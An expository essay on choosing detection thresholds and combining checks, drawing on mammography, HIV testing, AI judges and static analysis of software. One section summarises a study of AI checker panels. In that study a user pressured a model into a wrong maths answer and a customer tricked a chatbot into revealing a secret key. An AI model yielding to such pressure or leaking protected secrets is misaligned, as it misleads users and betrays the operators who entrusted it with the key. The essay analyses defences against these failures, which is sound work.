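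The blood test is useful only if its result can change what doctors do, so the threshold must lie between the 1.1% risk after a negative result and the 52% risk after a positive one. This means that a miss must be between about 0.9 and 90 times as bad as a false alarm. If a miss is 10 times as bad, the threshold is 9.1%, and doctors should investigate people who test positive and leave alone those who test negative. If it is 999 times as bad, the threshold is 0.1%. Even people who test negative are well above that, so doctors should investigate everybody, and the test is a waste of money.

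Most checkers produce a score, so the owner has to turn the threshold on *p* into a threshold on the score. Written in odds, the cost rule is to flag when

*p*₁(*x*) / *p*₀(*x*) > (C(false alarm) / C(miss)) × ((1 − *b*) / *b*)

The left-hand side is the likelihood ratio from the Neyman-Pearson lemma. The lemma left its constant *c* open, and here the costs and the base rate fix it. Take the two bell curves from before, with flawless items averaging 0 and flawed ones averaging 2, and let 1% of items be flawed:

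| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Flag when the probability exceeds | Score threshold | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 3.30 | 90% | 0.05% |
| 10 | 9.1% | 2.15 | 56% | 1.6% |
| 999 | 0.1% | −0.16 | 1.6% | 56% |

If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold misses 56% of the flaws. A lower threshold would do more harm through extra false alarms than it would prevent by catching more flaws. An owner who can't accept that miss rate has to improve the evidence or acknowledge that she considers a miss more than ten times as bad as a false alarm.

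An easy mistake is to choose the threshold on a test set in which half the items are flawed. Test sets often look like this because measuring sensitivity takes plenty of flawed cases. With a cost ratio of 10, such a set would put the best threshold at −0.15, whereas the best threshold for real items, of which 1% are flawed, is 2.15. The lower threshold would raise the false alarm rate on flawless items from 1.6% to 56%. The owner can avoid this by weighting the two error rates by the real base rate before she adds up the costs.

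The cost rule also needs accurate probabilities. If a checker gives items a 9% chance of being flawed and only 2% of them are, its owner will flag far too many. And the rule assigns the same cost to every false alarm, which is wrong when investigators are scarce, because the thousandth false alarm in a week may delay the investigation of a real flaw.

### Capping one error instead

An owner can also set the threshold without assigning costs to the errors, by capping one error rate and minimising the other, as Neyman and Pearson did. Breast screening programs do something close to this when they set targets for the share of women whom radiologists call back for further examination. *Radiologists' Performance at Reduced Recall Rates in Mammography* explains that programs adopted such targets to balance the number of women they call back against the number of cancers they find.

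A cap suits an owner who can't compare the two errors on one scale, or whose regulator has already set a limit. It also suits a clinic with a fixed number of biopsy appointments, although the clinic really needs to cap the number of alarms. A cap is also safer when the base rate is unknown or changes quickly, because the owner can measure error rates without knowing the base rate. The cost rule suits large numbers of similar decisions in which one owner bears the consequences of both errors and knows roughly how common the flaw is.

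Every cap on the miss rate implies a ratio between the cost of a miss and the cost of a false alarm. In the bell-curve example, a limit of 0.1% on misses put the threshold at a likelihood ratio of 1/65. If 1% of items are flawed, that threshold makes sense only if a miss costs about 6,500 times as much as a false alarm. If 10% are flawed, the ratio drops to about 590. An owner who keeps the cap fixed is therefore implicitly changing this ratio whenever the base rate changes.

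A cap on false alarms can also look stricter than it is. NASA's guidance recommends a limit of 1% for hardware inspections. That limit is strict when one part in ten has a crack, but when only one part in 10,000 does, a checker with a 1% false alarm rate that never misses a crack still raises about 100 false alarms for each real crack.

### Mammography in the United States and Denmark

Radiologists in different countries set very different thresholds for the same kind of image, so comparing their results gives a rough test of what extra alarms achieve. The clearest comparison is *Comparing sensitivity and specificity of screening mammography* (Kemp Jacobsen, O'Meara and colleagues, 2015), which used records of 2.9 million American mammograms and about 424,000 from two Danish programs, in Copenhagen and on the island of Funen. The women were all aged 50 to 69 and were screened between 1996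 and 2009.

In breast screening, the recall rate is the share of women whom radiologists flag and call back for further examination. This differs from "recall" in the sense of sensitivity. Like Nelson and colleagues, the researchers counted misses by following the women for a year, but they stopped following a woman earlier if she had her next screening. The figures are adjusted for age.

| | United States | Copenhagen | Funen |
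|---|---|---|---|
| **First screen:** women called back | 17.6% | 4.3% | 3.1% |
| Sensitivity | 91.8% | 90.5% | 92.5% |
| Specificity | 83.2% | 96.6% | 97.9% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 | 9.7 | 9.1 | 10.2 |
| **Later screens:** women called back | 8.8% | 1.8% | 1.4% |
| Sensitivity | 82.3% | 88.0% | 86.9% |
| Specificity | 91.6% | 98.8% | 99.2% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 | 4.3 | 5.8 | 5.5 |

At the first screen, American radiologists recalled 133 more women per 1,000 than radiologists in Copenhagen and found 0.6 more cancers per 1,000. If that difference in cancers were real, it would mean more than 200 extra recalls for each extra cancer found. But it could easily be due to chance, and radiologists on Funen, who recalled the fewest women of all, found slightly more cancers than the Americans. The Danish figures are too uncertain to rule out a difference in sensitivity of several percentage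 points, but nothing in the data suggests that the extra recalls led to many extra detections.

The Americans seem to do worse on both errors in the later screens, but the comparison is partly unfair because the women were screened at different intervals. Two-thirds of the American women came back after 9 to 17 months, while nearly all the Danish women waited about two years or longer. A longer gap gives cancers more time to grow, so radiologists find more of them. Among women who had waited 18 to 29 months, sensitivity was 85.0% in the United States, 87.5% in Copenhagen and 86.7% on Funen, which is too close to tell which was best. The difference in specificity did not shrink, with 91.5% in the United States against 98.8% in Copenhagen and 99.2% on Funen.

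If American radiologists had differed from Copenhagen's only in using a lower threshold on the same ROC curve, they should have caught more cancers than they did. Suppose that radiologists' suspicions follow two bell curves of equal width, one for women with cancer and one for women without. On the ROC curve that fits Copenhagen's first screens, the American false-alarm rate would then correspond to a sensitivity of about 98%, but the Americans reached 92%. A lower threshold therefore doesn't fully explain the difference, and American screening was probably on a lower curve.

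Under the same bell-curve assumption, if American radiologists raised their threshold to match Copenhagen's false-alarm rate without getting better at reading scans, their sensitivity would fall from 92% to about 70%, so they would recall fewer women but miss more cancers.

Double reading and more experienced radiologists may help explain why the reading was better in Denmark. In both Danish programs, two radiologists read each mammogram independently, and a senior colleague settled disagreements. At least one of the two was a senior radiologist who read at least 5,000 mammograms a year. Most American mammograms had one reader, who needed only 960 readings every two years. Kemp Jacobsen and colleagues also point to the scattered organisation of American screening, its looser guidelines (Europe accepted recall rates below 5%, the United States 10%) and the fear of lawsuits. Guidelines and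 lawsuits would mostly move the threshold, while experience and a second reader can improve the curve itself.

Some of the difference may come from the women screened and the records kept. More American women took hormones after menopause, which makes breast tissue denser and mammograms harder to read. The researchers could not adjust for hormone use, breast density or family history. Some American women may not have returned after an alarm because they lacked insurance, leaving their cancers unrecorded for a time and making American sensitivity look lower than it was. These missing records could explain only a little of the difference in false alarms, since nearly all the women called back had no cancer. Most American women start screening before 50, so those who had their first mammogram after 50 may be an unusual group.

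Denmark's false-positive rates were low nationally, not just at the two clinics. *Outcome of breast cancer screening in Denmark* reports a rate of about 2% in each round of the national program from 2008 to 2015.

### How false alarms add up

A woman who takes part in screening has many mammograms, and each one can raise a false alarm. If the chance is *f* each time and the results are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in *n* screens is

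1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

A checker with a 1% false-alarm rate that examines the same flawless item 100 times has a 63% chance of flagging it at least once. A person without cancer who takes ten yearly Galleri tests, each with a 0.45% false-alarm rate, has a 4.4% chance of at least one false alarm.

Jacobsen, Abraham and colleagues (2015), in *Comparison of cumulative false-positive risk of screening mammography*, counted false alarms among women who started screening between the ages of 50 and 69. After eight mammograms, 41.9% of the American women had received at least one false alarm, compared with 16.1% in Copenhagen and 7.4% on Funen. Radiologists raised false alarms most often at the first screen, when they usually had no earlier images to compare. In the United States the rate was 16.9% at the first screen and between 5% and 7% at later ones.

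Combining the American rates as if they were independent gives 47%, a little above the observed 41.9%. One possible reason is that some women are more prone to false alarms than others, so the same women get them repeatedly. Another is that the records included eight completed screens for only 950 of the more than 51,000 American women. The Copenhagen figure includes the program's first years, when radiologists raised many more false alarms. Without the first round of invitations, it drops to about 10%.

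Screening more often does not explain the American figure. Among women who had mammograms about every two years, the share who had a false alarm within six screens was 33.3% in the United States, 14.2% in Copenhagen and 5.8% on Funen. Two statistical methods, one common in American studies and the other in European studies, gave similar results on the same data. The risk elsewhere in Europe seems closer to Copenhagen's. *Cumulative risk of false positive test in relation to breast symptoms* found a risk of 18% after ten screens, and cites 23% from Norway and about 20% from Spain.

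A woman who gets a false alarm needs at least more images, and she may need a needle biopsy. *Long-term risk of screen-detected and interval breast cancer after false-positive results* also mentions distress and anxiety. Kemp Jacobsen and colleagues add that such experiences could make women less willing to return for screening, in which case false alarms would lead to missed cancers later. At later screens, one in 21 of the American women called back had cancer, compared with one in three of the Danish women.

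Some false alarms may be responses to something real. *Breast Cancer Incidence After a False-Positive Mammography Result* followed about 497,000 women, most of them born in Sweden. Within 20 years, 11.3% of those with a false alarm developed breast cancer, compared with 7.3% of the others. In some of these women, the radiologists may have seen an early cancer that the follow-up examination missed. But other studies have found the extra risk more than six years after the alarm, which suggests that some women have tissue that looks suspicious and is more likely to become cancerous. Either way, the base rate of cancer is higher among women who have had a false alarm, so by Bayes' rule a new alarm is more likely to be correct for them than for other women.

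## Lowering both errors at once: better evidence, second tests and a third answer

Moving the threshold can't reduce both errors at once. To do that, an owner has to get more out of the evidence, combine several checks, or let the checker answer "don't know" and hand the case to someone else.

### Better evidence: AI support for mammography

The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI could help radiologists read mammograms. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two groups (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, an AI program marked suspicious areas for the radiologists and gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it.

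| | With AI support | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (95% interval) | 80.5% (76.4–84.2%) | 73.8% (68.9–78.3%) |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Under the bell-curve assumption used for the American and Danish radiologists, lowering the control group's threshold until sensitivity reached 80.5% would have raised the false-alarm rate from 1.5% to about 2.6%, or 11 more false alarms per 1,000 women without cancer. With AI support the false-alarm rate did not change, and Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 44% less reading work. Clinics must pay for the software, but they need fewer hours from radiologists, who are in short supply. Because the trial tested the whole package, we can't separate the gain from marking the images from the gain from giving riskier images a second reader.

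The evidence on interval cancers, which surface between screening rounds and are used to count misses, is weaker. They were 12% less common with AI support, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. In this non-inferiority trial, the researchers had decided beforehand to accept AI support as no worse if they could rule out an increase of 20%, and they narrowly did. This doesn't prove that AI support reduces interval cancers, although Lund University's headline was "Fewer missed cancer cases".

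The gain in sensitivity is statistically clearer than the fall in interval cancers because it comes mostly from extra cancers found at screening. Given the sensitivities and the number of interval cancers (82 with AI support and 93 without), radiologists must have found about 338 cancers at screening in the AI group and 262 in the control group. That is about 76 more cancers found but only 11 fewer interval cancers. As in the Galleri trial, some of the extra cancers probably have counterparts in the control group that are still undetected, and others may be harmless. It is mildly reassuring that the gain appeared for invasive cancers and not for in-situ ones, which haven't spread into the surrounding tissue and are more often harmless.

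### Combining two or three tests

Suppose two tests have sensitivities *s*₁ and *s*₂ and false-alarm rates *f*₁ and *f*₂, and their errors are independent. That is, among flawed items and among flawless ones, an error by one test does not change the chance that the other errs.

If the owner flags an item when either test flags it, she misses a flaw only when both tests miss it, and she passes a flawless item only when both pass it:

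sensitivity = 1 − (1 − *s*₁)(1 − *s*₂)

specificity = (1 − *f*₁)(1 − *f*₂)

If she flags an item only when both tests flag it, she catches a flaw only when both catch it, and she raises a false alarm only when both do:

sensitivity = *s*₁*s*₂

specificity = 1 − *f*₁*f*₂

Böttcher, D'Orsogna and Chou (2025) derive these formulas, and one for a majority vote of three tests, in *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making*. If each test has the same miss rate *m*, the majority misses the flaw when exactly two tests miss it or all three do, which has probability 3*m*²(1 − *m*) + *m*³. The same formula gives the majority's false-alarm rate when *m* is replaced by the false-alarm rate of each test.

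Here are the results for tests with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity when 1% of items are flawed. The owner stops testing an item as soon as further results can't change the verdict.

| Rule | Sensitivity | Specificity | Tests per 1,000 items | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 95% | 95% | 1,000 | 16% |
| Flag if either flags | 99.75% | 90.25% | 1,941 | 9% |
| Flag only if both flag | 90.25% | 99.75% | 1,059 | 78% |
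| Majority of three | 99.3% | 99.3% | 2,095 | 58% |

Each of the two-test rules cuts one error rate to a twentieth and nearly doubles the other, which is a much better trade than moving the threshold of a single test. If the owner had lowered the threshold of a single bell-curve test until its specificity fell to 90.25%, she would have missed 2.3% of the flaws instead of 0.25%.

When flaws are rare, requiring a second test to confirm each flag also adds little testing, because only the few flagged items need it. Flagging an item if either test flags it requires a second test on nearly every item.

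The majority vote reduces both errors, but only if each test is right more than half the time on flawed items and on flawless ones. Böttcher and colleagues cite a sensitivity of 34.3% for one rapid COVID-19 test in patients with symptoms. A majority vote of three such tests would have a sensitivity of 27%, because at least two of the three would usually miss the infection. Voting can also make a flaw more likely to be missed if most checkers find it hard to detect, even if they are good on average.

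### Shared blind spots

Independence is a strong assumption, because two tests often miss the same flaws. Some flaws are hard to see, and tests tend to look for similar signs. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* points out that this dependence makes the second test less sensitive in the cases the first test has passed.

The chance that both tests miss a flaw is then *m*₁*m*₂ plus a covariance, a correction that *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs* uses for tests of a disease in sheep. For two tests with the same miss rate *m* and a correlation *ρ* between their misses,

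chance that both miss = *m*² + *ρm*(1 − *m*)

With *m* at 5% and *ρ* at 0.5, the chance that both tests miss is 2.6%, ten times the 0.25% under independence. If false alarms are equally correlated, "flag if either flags" has a false-alarm rate of 7.4%. A single test with its threshold lowered to give the same false-alarm rate would miss 3.3%, so most of the benefit of the second test is lost.

Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, describe patients in Oxford with possible symptoms of bowel cancer who twice took a stool test for traces of blood. The first test caught 9 of the 10 cancers and raised 129 false alarms among the 1,299 patients without cancer. Flagging patients with either result positive added 48 false alarms but caught no more cancers, because the second test missed the same cancer as the first. Sensitivity stayed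 at 90%, though it should have risen to 99% if the two tests' errors were independent.

With only ten cancers, the 90% is very uncertain (the interval runs from 60% to 98%). The false alarms are better evidence of dependence. Among the patients without cancer, 63 tested positive both times, when about 11 would be expected if the two results were independent. Repeating a test averages out variation between samples, but someone who bleeds for a reason other than cancer will probably test positive again.

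AI judges, which are models that grade the answers of other models, share errors too. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates how many independent judges a panel of *k* judges is worth with the formula

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

where *φ* is the average correlation between two judges' errors. For nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, this comes to 2.18. Adding more judges of the same kind would barely help, since the formula can never exceed 1/*φ*, or about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of the items, or 51 in total, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

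Choosing more varied judges does not solve the problem by itself. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), a panel of ten judges was equivalent to 3.51 independent ones, and changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors. A unanimous verdict from such a panel is therefore much weaker evidence than ten independent votes.

### The WHO sequence for diagnosing HIV

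The World Health Organization (WHO) combines tests in a way that takes both costs and shared errors into account. WHO's *Consolidated guidelines on differentiated HIV testing services* (2024) recommends the following sequence for adults and for children older than 18 months:

1. Everyone takes the most sensitive test. Those who test negative get a negative result, and that is the end of it.
2. Those who test positive take a different test, chosen for its higher specificity. If it is negative, the health worker repeats the first test. A negative repeat gives a negative result, and a positive repeat gives an inconclusive one.
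3. Those who test positive on both tests take a third, also highly specific. If it is positive too, the diagnosis is HIV. If not, the result is inconclusive.
4. Anyone with an inconclusive result comes back after 14 days and starts again.

The most sensitive test has to come first because a negative result on it ends the testing, so no later test can catch an infection it misses. The later tests only need to rule out false positives.

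WHO used to accept two positive tests in countries where more than 5% of people had HIV. As more people learned their status, fewer of those coming for a test had an undiagnosed infection, so the share of false diagnoses rose. WHO's *Preventing HIV misdiagnosis* (2023) gives modelled results per 100,000 people tested when 1% of them have HIV:

| | Two positive tests required | Three positive tests required |
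|---|---|---|
| False diagnoses of HIV | 47 | 1 |
| Missed infections | 10 | 12 |
| Inconclusive results | 41 | 87 |
| Positive diagnoses that are correct | 95.4% | 99.9% |
| Cost | $365,198 | $366,830 |

The third test prevents 46 false diagnoses, each of which could put someone on lifelong treatment they don't need. It adds only 0.4% to the cost, because only about 1,000 of the 100,000 people take it. But the program also misses two more infections and has to ask about 46 more people to come back.

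The number of false diagnoses falls by a factor of 50 if the third test has 98% specificity and its errors are independent of the other tests' errors. Real tests may do worse, because something in a person's blood can cause false positives on several of them. WHO therefore tells countries to choose three products that share as few false positives as possible, and to check this in a study before buying them. Even if the third test wrongly confirmed one in five of the 47 false diagnoses, about 99% of positive diagnoses would be correct, which just meets WHO's target.

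Using different test products doesn't protect against a mislabelled blood sample, since all three tests would use the wrong person's blood. This is one reason WHO also recommends that a different health worker repeat the testing before treatment starts, ideally at another site.

WHO rejects using a third test to break the tie when the first is positive and the second negative. If three independent tests each just meet WHO's minimum standards of 99% sensitivity and 98% specificity, and 1% of the people tested have HIV, someone who tests positive, then negative, then positive has only a 20% chance of being infected. The two positive results greatly raise the odds of infection, but those odds started at 1 to 99 and the negative result lowers them again. In one study that WHO cites, tiebreakers accounted for 123 of 129 false diagnoses.

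### Repeated checking by identical AI models

An AI model can check the same answer many times, and its verdicts vary because its output is partly random. *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs* (Watts and Sokol, 2026) uses this variation in a method called repeated checking with regeneration. One model writes an answer and *n* identical checkers vote on it. If at least *k* approve, the system releases the answer. Otherwise the model writes a new answer and the checkers vote again.

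They tried it on two tasks with older OpenAI models. In one, a user insisted on a wrong answer to a mathematics problem, and the model ended up with a wrong answer 62% of the time. In the other, a customer tried to trick a chatbot into revealing a secret key, and succeeded 22% of the time.

| | Mathematics problem | Secret key |
|---|---|---|
| Bad answers that one checker approves (misses) | 20.6% | 18.4% |
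| Good answers that one checker rejects (false alarms) | 27.1% | 4.7% |
| Bad answers among those released, without checking | 62% | 22% |
| Predicted with six checkers, all bad answers equally convincing | 15.5% | 2.2% |
| Predicted with six checkers, some more convincing than others | 17.2% | 4.2% |
| Measured over 1,000 released answers | 15.6% | 3.2% |

(The paper gives the threshold as four approvals out of six, but its formula produces the predictions in the fourth row only with a threshold of three.)

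Voting clearly helped, but on the mathematics problem the six checks and the discarded attempts made each released answer cost about 6.6 times as much as an unchecked one. Watts and Sokol estimate that more checkers and a well-chosen threshold could cut the failure rate to one in a trillion, at 109 times the cost of an unchecked answer for the mathematics problem and 160 times for the secret key.

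That forecast holds only if the votes on any one answer are independent and the answer that checkers are most likely to approve is a good one. Independence is plausible if the checkers run separately and differ only by chance. More votes give a more exact estimate of how often the checker approves an answer, but they can't correct a checker that consistently approves a bad one. If a bad answer has the highest approval rate, adding checkers and raising the threshold will eventually make the system release almost only that answer.

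A less extreme case is enough to rule out a failure rate of one in a trillion. Suppose that one generated answer in 1,000 is bad but so convincing that checkers approve it as often as good ones. The failure rate then stays above one in 1,000 however many checkers vote. The secret-key estimate is based on a sample of 50 answers, and a sample that size would include such an answer only about one time in 20. Watts and Sokol acknowledge that nobody can entirely guarantee their condition when the number of possible answers is enormous, and they present the experiments as a proof of concept. By the rule of three, showing directly that the failure rate is below one in a trillion would take about three trillion released answers without a failure.

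### The answer "don't know"

A checker can also decline to decide. It can abstain, which means giving no verdict, or refer the case to a person or a better test. WHO's inconclusive result is a referral to a later date, and some AI products pass a suspicious request to a weaker model instead of refusing it.

Referral needs two thresholds. The checker passes items that score below the lower one, flags items that score above the upper one, and refers everything in between. In the earlier example, flawless items score evenly from 0 to 10 and flawed ones from 8 to 18. If the checker refers everything between 8 and 10, it refers a fifth of the items and makes no errors on the rest.

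The costs determine where the thresholds should be. Suppose a miss costs as much as 10 false alarms, and a referral costs a fifth of a false alarm and always gives the right answer. Comparing expected costs as before, we find that referring an item costs less than passing it when its probability of being flawed is above 2%, and less than flagging it when that probability is below 80%. If the receiver makes errors, their expected cost has to be added to the cost of a referral, which narrows the range where referral is the best choice.

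The error rates of the whole system depend on the receiver as well. If the checker misses a share *m* of the flaws outright and refers a share *r*, and the receiver misses a share *m*ᵣ of those, then

overall miss rate = *m* + *r* × *m*ᵣ

and the same holds for false alarms. Take the bell curves with means 2 apart, and set the thresholds so that the checker itself makes only 1% of each error. It then has to refer 62% of all items.

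| Arrangement | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold, no referral | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| Referral to perfect reviewers | 1% | 1% |
| Referral to reviewers with 10% misses and 5% false alarms | 7.2% | 4.1% |
| The same reviewers, who have time for only half the cases, while the rest pass | 35% | 2.5% |

In the last row, the system misses more than twice as many flaws as it would with no referral. Flagging the unreviewed cases instead would raise the false-alarm rate to about 33%. An owner with too few reviewers should narrow the referral range until the reviewers can keep up, or improve the evidence first. With means 4 apart, the checker reaches the same 1% error rates by referring fewer than 4% of items.

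The reviewers' error rates must be measured on referred cases. The checker found these cases hard and people may too, so a reviewer who misses 2% of ordinary flaws could easily miss 10% of the flaws in them.

Abstention can also easily make a checker's error rates misleadingly low. A checker that refers every case makes no errors of its own, but it is as trivial as one that flags everything or one that flags nothing. Anyone who reports error rates for a checker that can abstain should also report how often it abstains.

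When a checker gives no usable score, its owner can refer the cases on which several checkers disagree. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) describes a system that calls in a symbolic verifier, a program that checks logic by exact rules, only when five AI models split three to two. This saves money because one more vote can change the outcome only when the panel is nearly tied. But it misses errors that the whole panel shares. The 51 items on which all nine AI judges were wrong would never have reached the verifier, so an owner who refers cases by disagreement should also refer a random sample of the unanimous ones.

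## Checking software by proof, by static analysis and by test

People who read mammograms and blood tests make errors because the evidence is uncertain. A program's source code and the rules of its programming language determine what the program does on every input. People can therefore check software by static analysis, which means examining the code without running it, as well as by running tests. But even with all this evidence, no checking program can correctly tell, for every program, whether that program can crash.

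### Rice's theorem

Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951 that no program can decide any non-trivial property of what programs do. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. Deciding it means giving the right answer for every program in finite time. "Can crash" and "always finishes" are both non-trivial. The theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as whether it contains "if".

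The proof relies on the halting problem, which is to find out whether a given program ever finishes on a given input. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no program can solve it. Suppose a program H could. Then we could write a program D that reads the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program finishes when given its own text as input. D then loops forever if H's answer is yes and stops if it is no. If we run D on its own text, it finishes exactly when H's answer is that it doesn't, so H is wrong about D.

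Now suppose that a checker C could always decide whether a program can crash. We could use C to find out whether any program P finishes on an input *i*:

1. Write a new program Q that runs P on *i* inside an emulator. If P crashes, the emulator treats this as an ordinary stop, and Q carries on.
2. Make Q divide by zero as its last step.
3. Give the text of Q to C, without running Q.

Q reaches the division by zero and crashes exactly when P finishes on *i*. C would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so no such checker exists. Replacing the division by zero with a different last step gives the same result for other properties.

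The proof assumes a computer with unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of states, so a checker could in principle go through them all. But a single kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, a number with almost 2,500 digits.

### What remains possible

A checker is sound if it never misses a flaw of the kind it covers, and complete if it never raises a false alarm. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a checker that flags everything is sound and one that flags nothing is complete. Rice's theorem rules out a checker that is both sound and complete for all programs and always finishes.

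A useful sound checker passes only programs that it can prove flawless. It flags the rest, including flawless programs for which it finds no proof. A useful complete checker flags a program only when it can demonstrate a flaw, for instance with an input that causes a crash, and passes the rest.

An owner can also combine the two by using a checker that passes programs it can prove free of flaws, flags those in which it can demonstrate a flaw, and returns "unknown" for the rest. Any such checker will return "unknown" for infinitely many programs. If there were only finitely many, adding a table of the right answers for them would produce the perfect checker that Rice's theorem rules out.

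The last option is to restrict the programs that people may write. If a language allows only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before they start, and no function may call itself, every program finishes, so nobody needs to check whether it will. Many languages have a milder restriction, a type system. The compiler rejects any program that might, say, divide a number by a word, including some programs in which the offending line could never run. Those rejections are false alarms too, and the programmer rewrites the code to avoid them.

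### The square root of *x* times *x*

Suppose a program computes √(*x* × *x*) for some *x* between −5 and 5, and would crash if it took the square root of a negative number. The program never crashes, because a square is never negative.

A simple static analyser keeps a range for each quantity instead of its exact value. To multiply two ranges, it multiplies their end points and keeps the smallest and largest results. Here both factors lie between −5 and 5, so the range for *x* × *x* is −25 to 25. This includes negative numbers, so the analyser raises an alarm. The false alarm occurs because the analyser treats the two factors as unrelated, as if one could be −5 while the other was 5.

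A more precise analyser can split the problem into two cases. If *x* is between −5 and 0, both factors are negative or zero, so the product lies between 0 and 25. If *x* is between 0 and 5, the product lies in the same range. The alarm disappears, and the analyser is still sound because the two cases cover every possible *x*.

Splitting doesn't remove every false alarm. Suppose the program copies *x* into *y* and computes √(*x* − *y*). The difference is always zero, but if both variables range from 0 to 5, the analyser calculates a range of −5 to 5 and warns about the square root of a negative number. To avoid this false alarm, it has to record the relation between the variables as well as their ranges. Each such refinement removes some kinds of false alarm, but by Rice's theorem there will always be others.

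A tester would run √(*x* × *x*) on a few inputs, see no crash and raise no false alarm. But suppose the program computes 1/(√(*x* × *x*) − 3), which divides by zero when *x* is 3 or −3:

| Checker | √(*x* × *x*), which never crashes | 1/(√(*x* × *x*) − 3), which crashes at 3 and −3 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple ranges | false alarm | correct alarm |
| Ranges with two cases | correct pass | correct alarm |
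| Tests at −5, −1, 0, 2 and 5 | correct pass | miss |

If *x* is a whole number from −5 to 5, 11 tests cover every case, so neither false positives nor false negatives are possible. If *x* is a 64-bit floating-point number, the usual format for fractions, there are about 9 billion billion values in that range, and testing them all at a billion per second would take almost 300 years.

The range analysis is a small example of abstract interpretation, a theory that Patrick and Radhia Cousot developed in the 1970s. The analyser computes an over-approximation, a set that contains every state the program can reach and usually some that it can't. If the set contains no error, the program has none. As *On Algebra of Program Correctness and Incorrectness* explains, over-approximation can cause false alarms but no misses, while testing works with an under-approximation, which can miss errors but causes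 no false alarms.

The analyser can't follow millions of loop repetitions one by one, so after a few it replaces the growing range of a variable with a much wider guess, a step called widening. It then checks that another repetition would stay inside that guess. A guess that is too wide can cause false alarms but not missed flaws.

### How Astrée got to zero alarms

Astrée, which a group at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris began building in 2001, is a sound analyser for C programs. It checks for run-time errors such as division by zero, numbers too large for their format, and access outside an array's bounds.

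A sound analyser is of little use if it raises too many false alarms. According to École Normale Supérieure's *The Astrée Static Analyzer*, general-purpose analysers typically raise false alarms on 10% to 20% of a program's basic operations. Even a rate of 1% would mean 1,000 false alarms in a program with 100,000 operations. If that program had ten real errors, 99% of the alarms would be false.

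In *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software* (2003), Blanchet, Cousot and colleagues describe how they reduced the number of false alarms. They started with a control program of 132,000 lines that had run for ten years without a run-time error, so they could presume that any alarms about it were false. Their earlier analyser raised 1,200 alarms. They picked one, traced it back to the point where the analysis had lost precision, improved the analyser there and ran it again. One cause often accounted for dozens or hundreds of alarms, because a range of values that is too wide early in a program makes later ranges too wide. Eventually 11 alarms remained, or 3 for some versions of the program.

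This worked because the programs were so alike. Each one initialises its variables and then repeats a loop forever, in which it reads the sensors, computes, writes the outputs and waits for the next clock tick. Another program generates most of the code from engineers' diagrams. The code never requests new memory while running, functions never call themselves, and the same kinds of calculation recur. Blanchet and colleagues could therefore build special methods for those calculations, such as one for the digital filters that smooth sensor readings. Another method, called octagons, records limits on the sums and differences of pairs of variables, which also removes the false alarm on √(*x* − *y*).

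Tracking all pairs among 10,000 variables would have taken too long, so Astrée applies octagons to small groups of variables that occur together in the code. It formed 2,600 groups, of which only 400 improved the result. Reusing only those 400 cut the running time from 100 minutes to 40.

The École Normale Supérieure reports that in November 2003 Astrée proved that the main flight control software of the Airbus A340 had no run-time errors, without raising any false alarms. The researchers had moved to a better ROC curve, removing false alarms without accepting any misses.

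Airbus engineers later repeated the exercise on another control program, of about 200,000 lines. In *Astrée*, Delmas and Souyris give the number of alarms at each stage:

| Stage | Alarms |
|---|---|
| First run | 467 |
| Widening half as often | 327 |
| Separate analysis for each position in a table | 11 |
| End of the process | 0 |

Many of the first alarms came from one routine that made the computed ranges about 200 times wider. After two such steps, Astrée could no longer rule out numbers too large for the computer. The engineers could not fix this themselves, so Astrée's developers added an option for less frequent widening. The next group of alarms concerned a division by the difference between two neighbouring table entries. Those entries were never equal, but Astrée had combined all positions in the table into one range. Analysing each position separately solved the problem in the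 same way as splitting *x* into two cases.

One of the last 11 alarms was correct. The program checked that two hardware registers each held at least 25, then read them again and divided a constant by their sum. The registers could change between the two readings, so the sum could be zero and the division could crash the program. A test would have caught this only if the registers had changed at exactly that moment.

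Delmas and Souyris insist that someone must investigate every alarm, because Astrée analyses later code as if the flagged operation had gone well. Suppose one line of a program writes outside an array and overwrites *x* with zero, and the next line divides by *x*. Astrée flags the first line but not the second, so a person who wrongly dismisses the first alarm misses both errors. Even with a sound analyser, then, errors can be missed if the person reading the alarms makes a mistake, which is probably more likely after she has dismissed 1,000 false alarms in a row.

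### Why this does not contradict Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem rules out a checker that is right about all programs, but not one that is right about a particular program. For any single program, either "always answer yes" or "always answer no" gives the right verdict, although we may not know which. For a finite list of programs, a table of answers is enough. Blanchet and colleagues cite a similar result for abstract interpretation, that any finite class of programs can be analysed without false alarms, given the right choice of what the analyser records.

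The theorem gives no method for finding that choice, and the researchers found it by hand. They also wanted the analyser to work on future programs of the same family, but no result guaranteed zero alarms on those. Delmas and Souyris warn that any change to a program can bring false alarms back, and that the developers may then have to adapt the tool.

They saw this with a data format conversion program at the edge of the family. The program reads a table that has meaningful entries only up to position 1,118, but Astrée calculated that it might read as far as position 1,458. The engineers split the analysis into cases, but the alarm remained, so the developers had to improve Astrée again. Programs that do several things at once were outside the family, and Miné and Delmas describe an extension for them, AstréeA.

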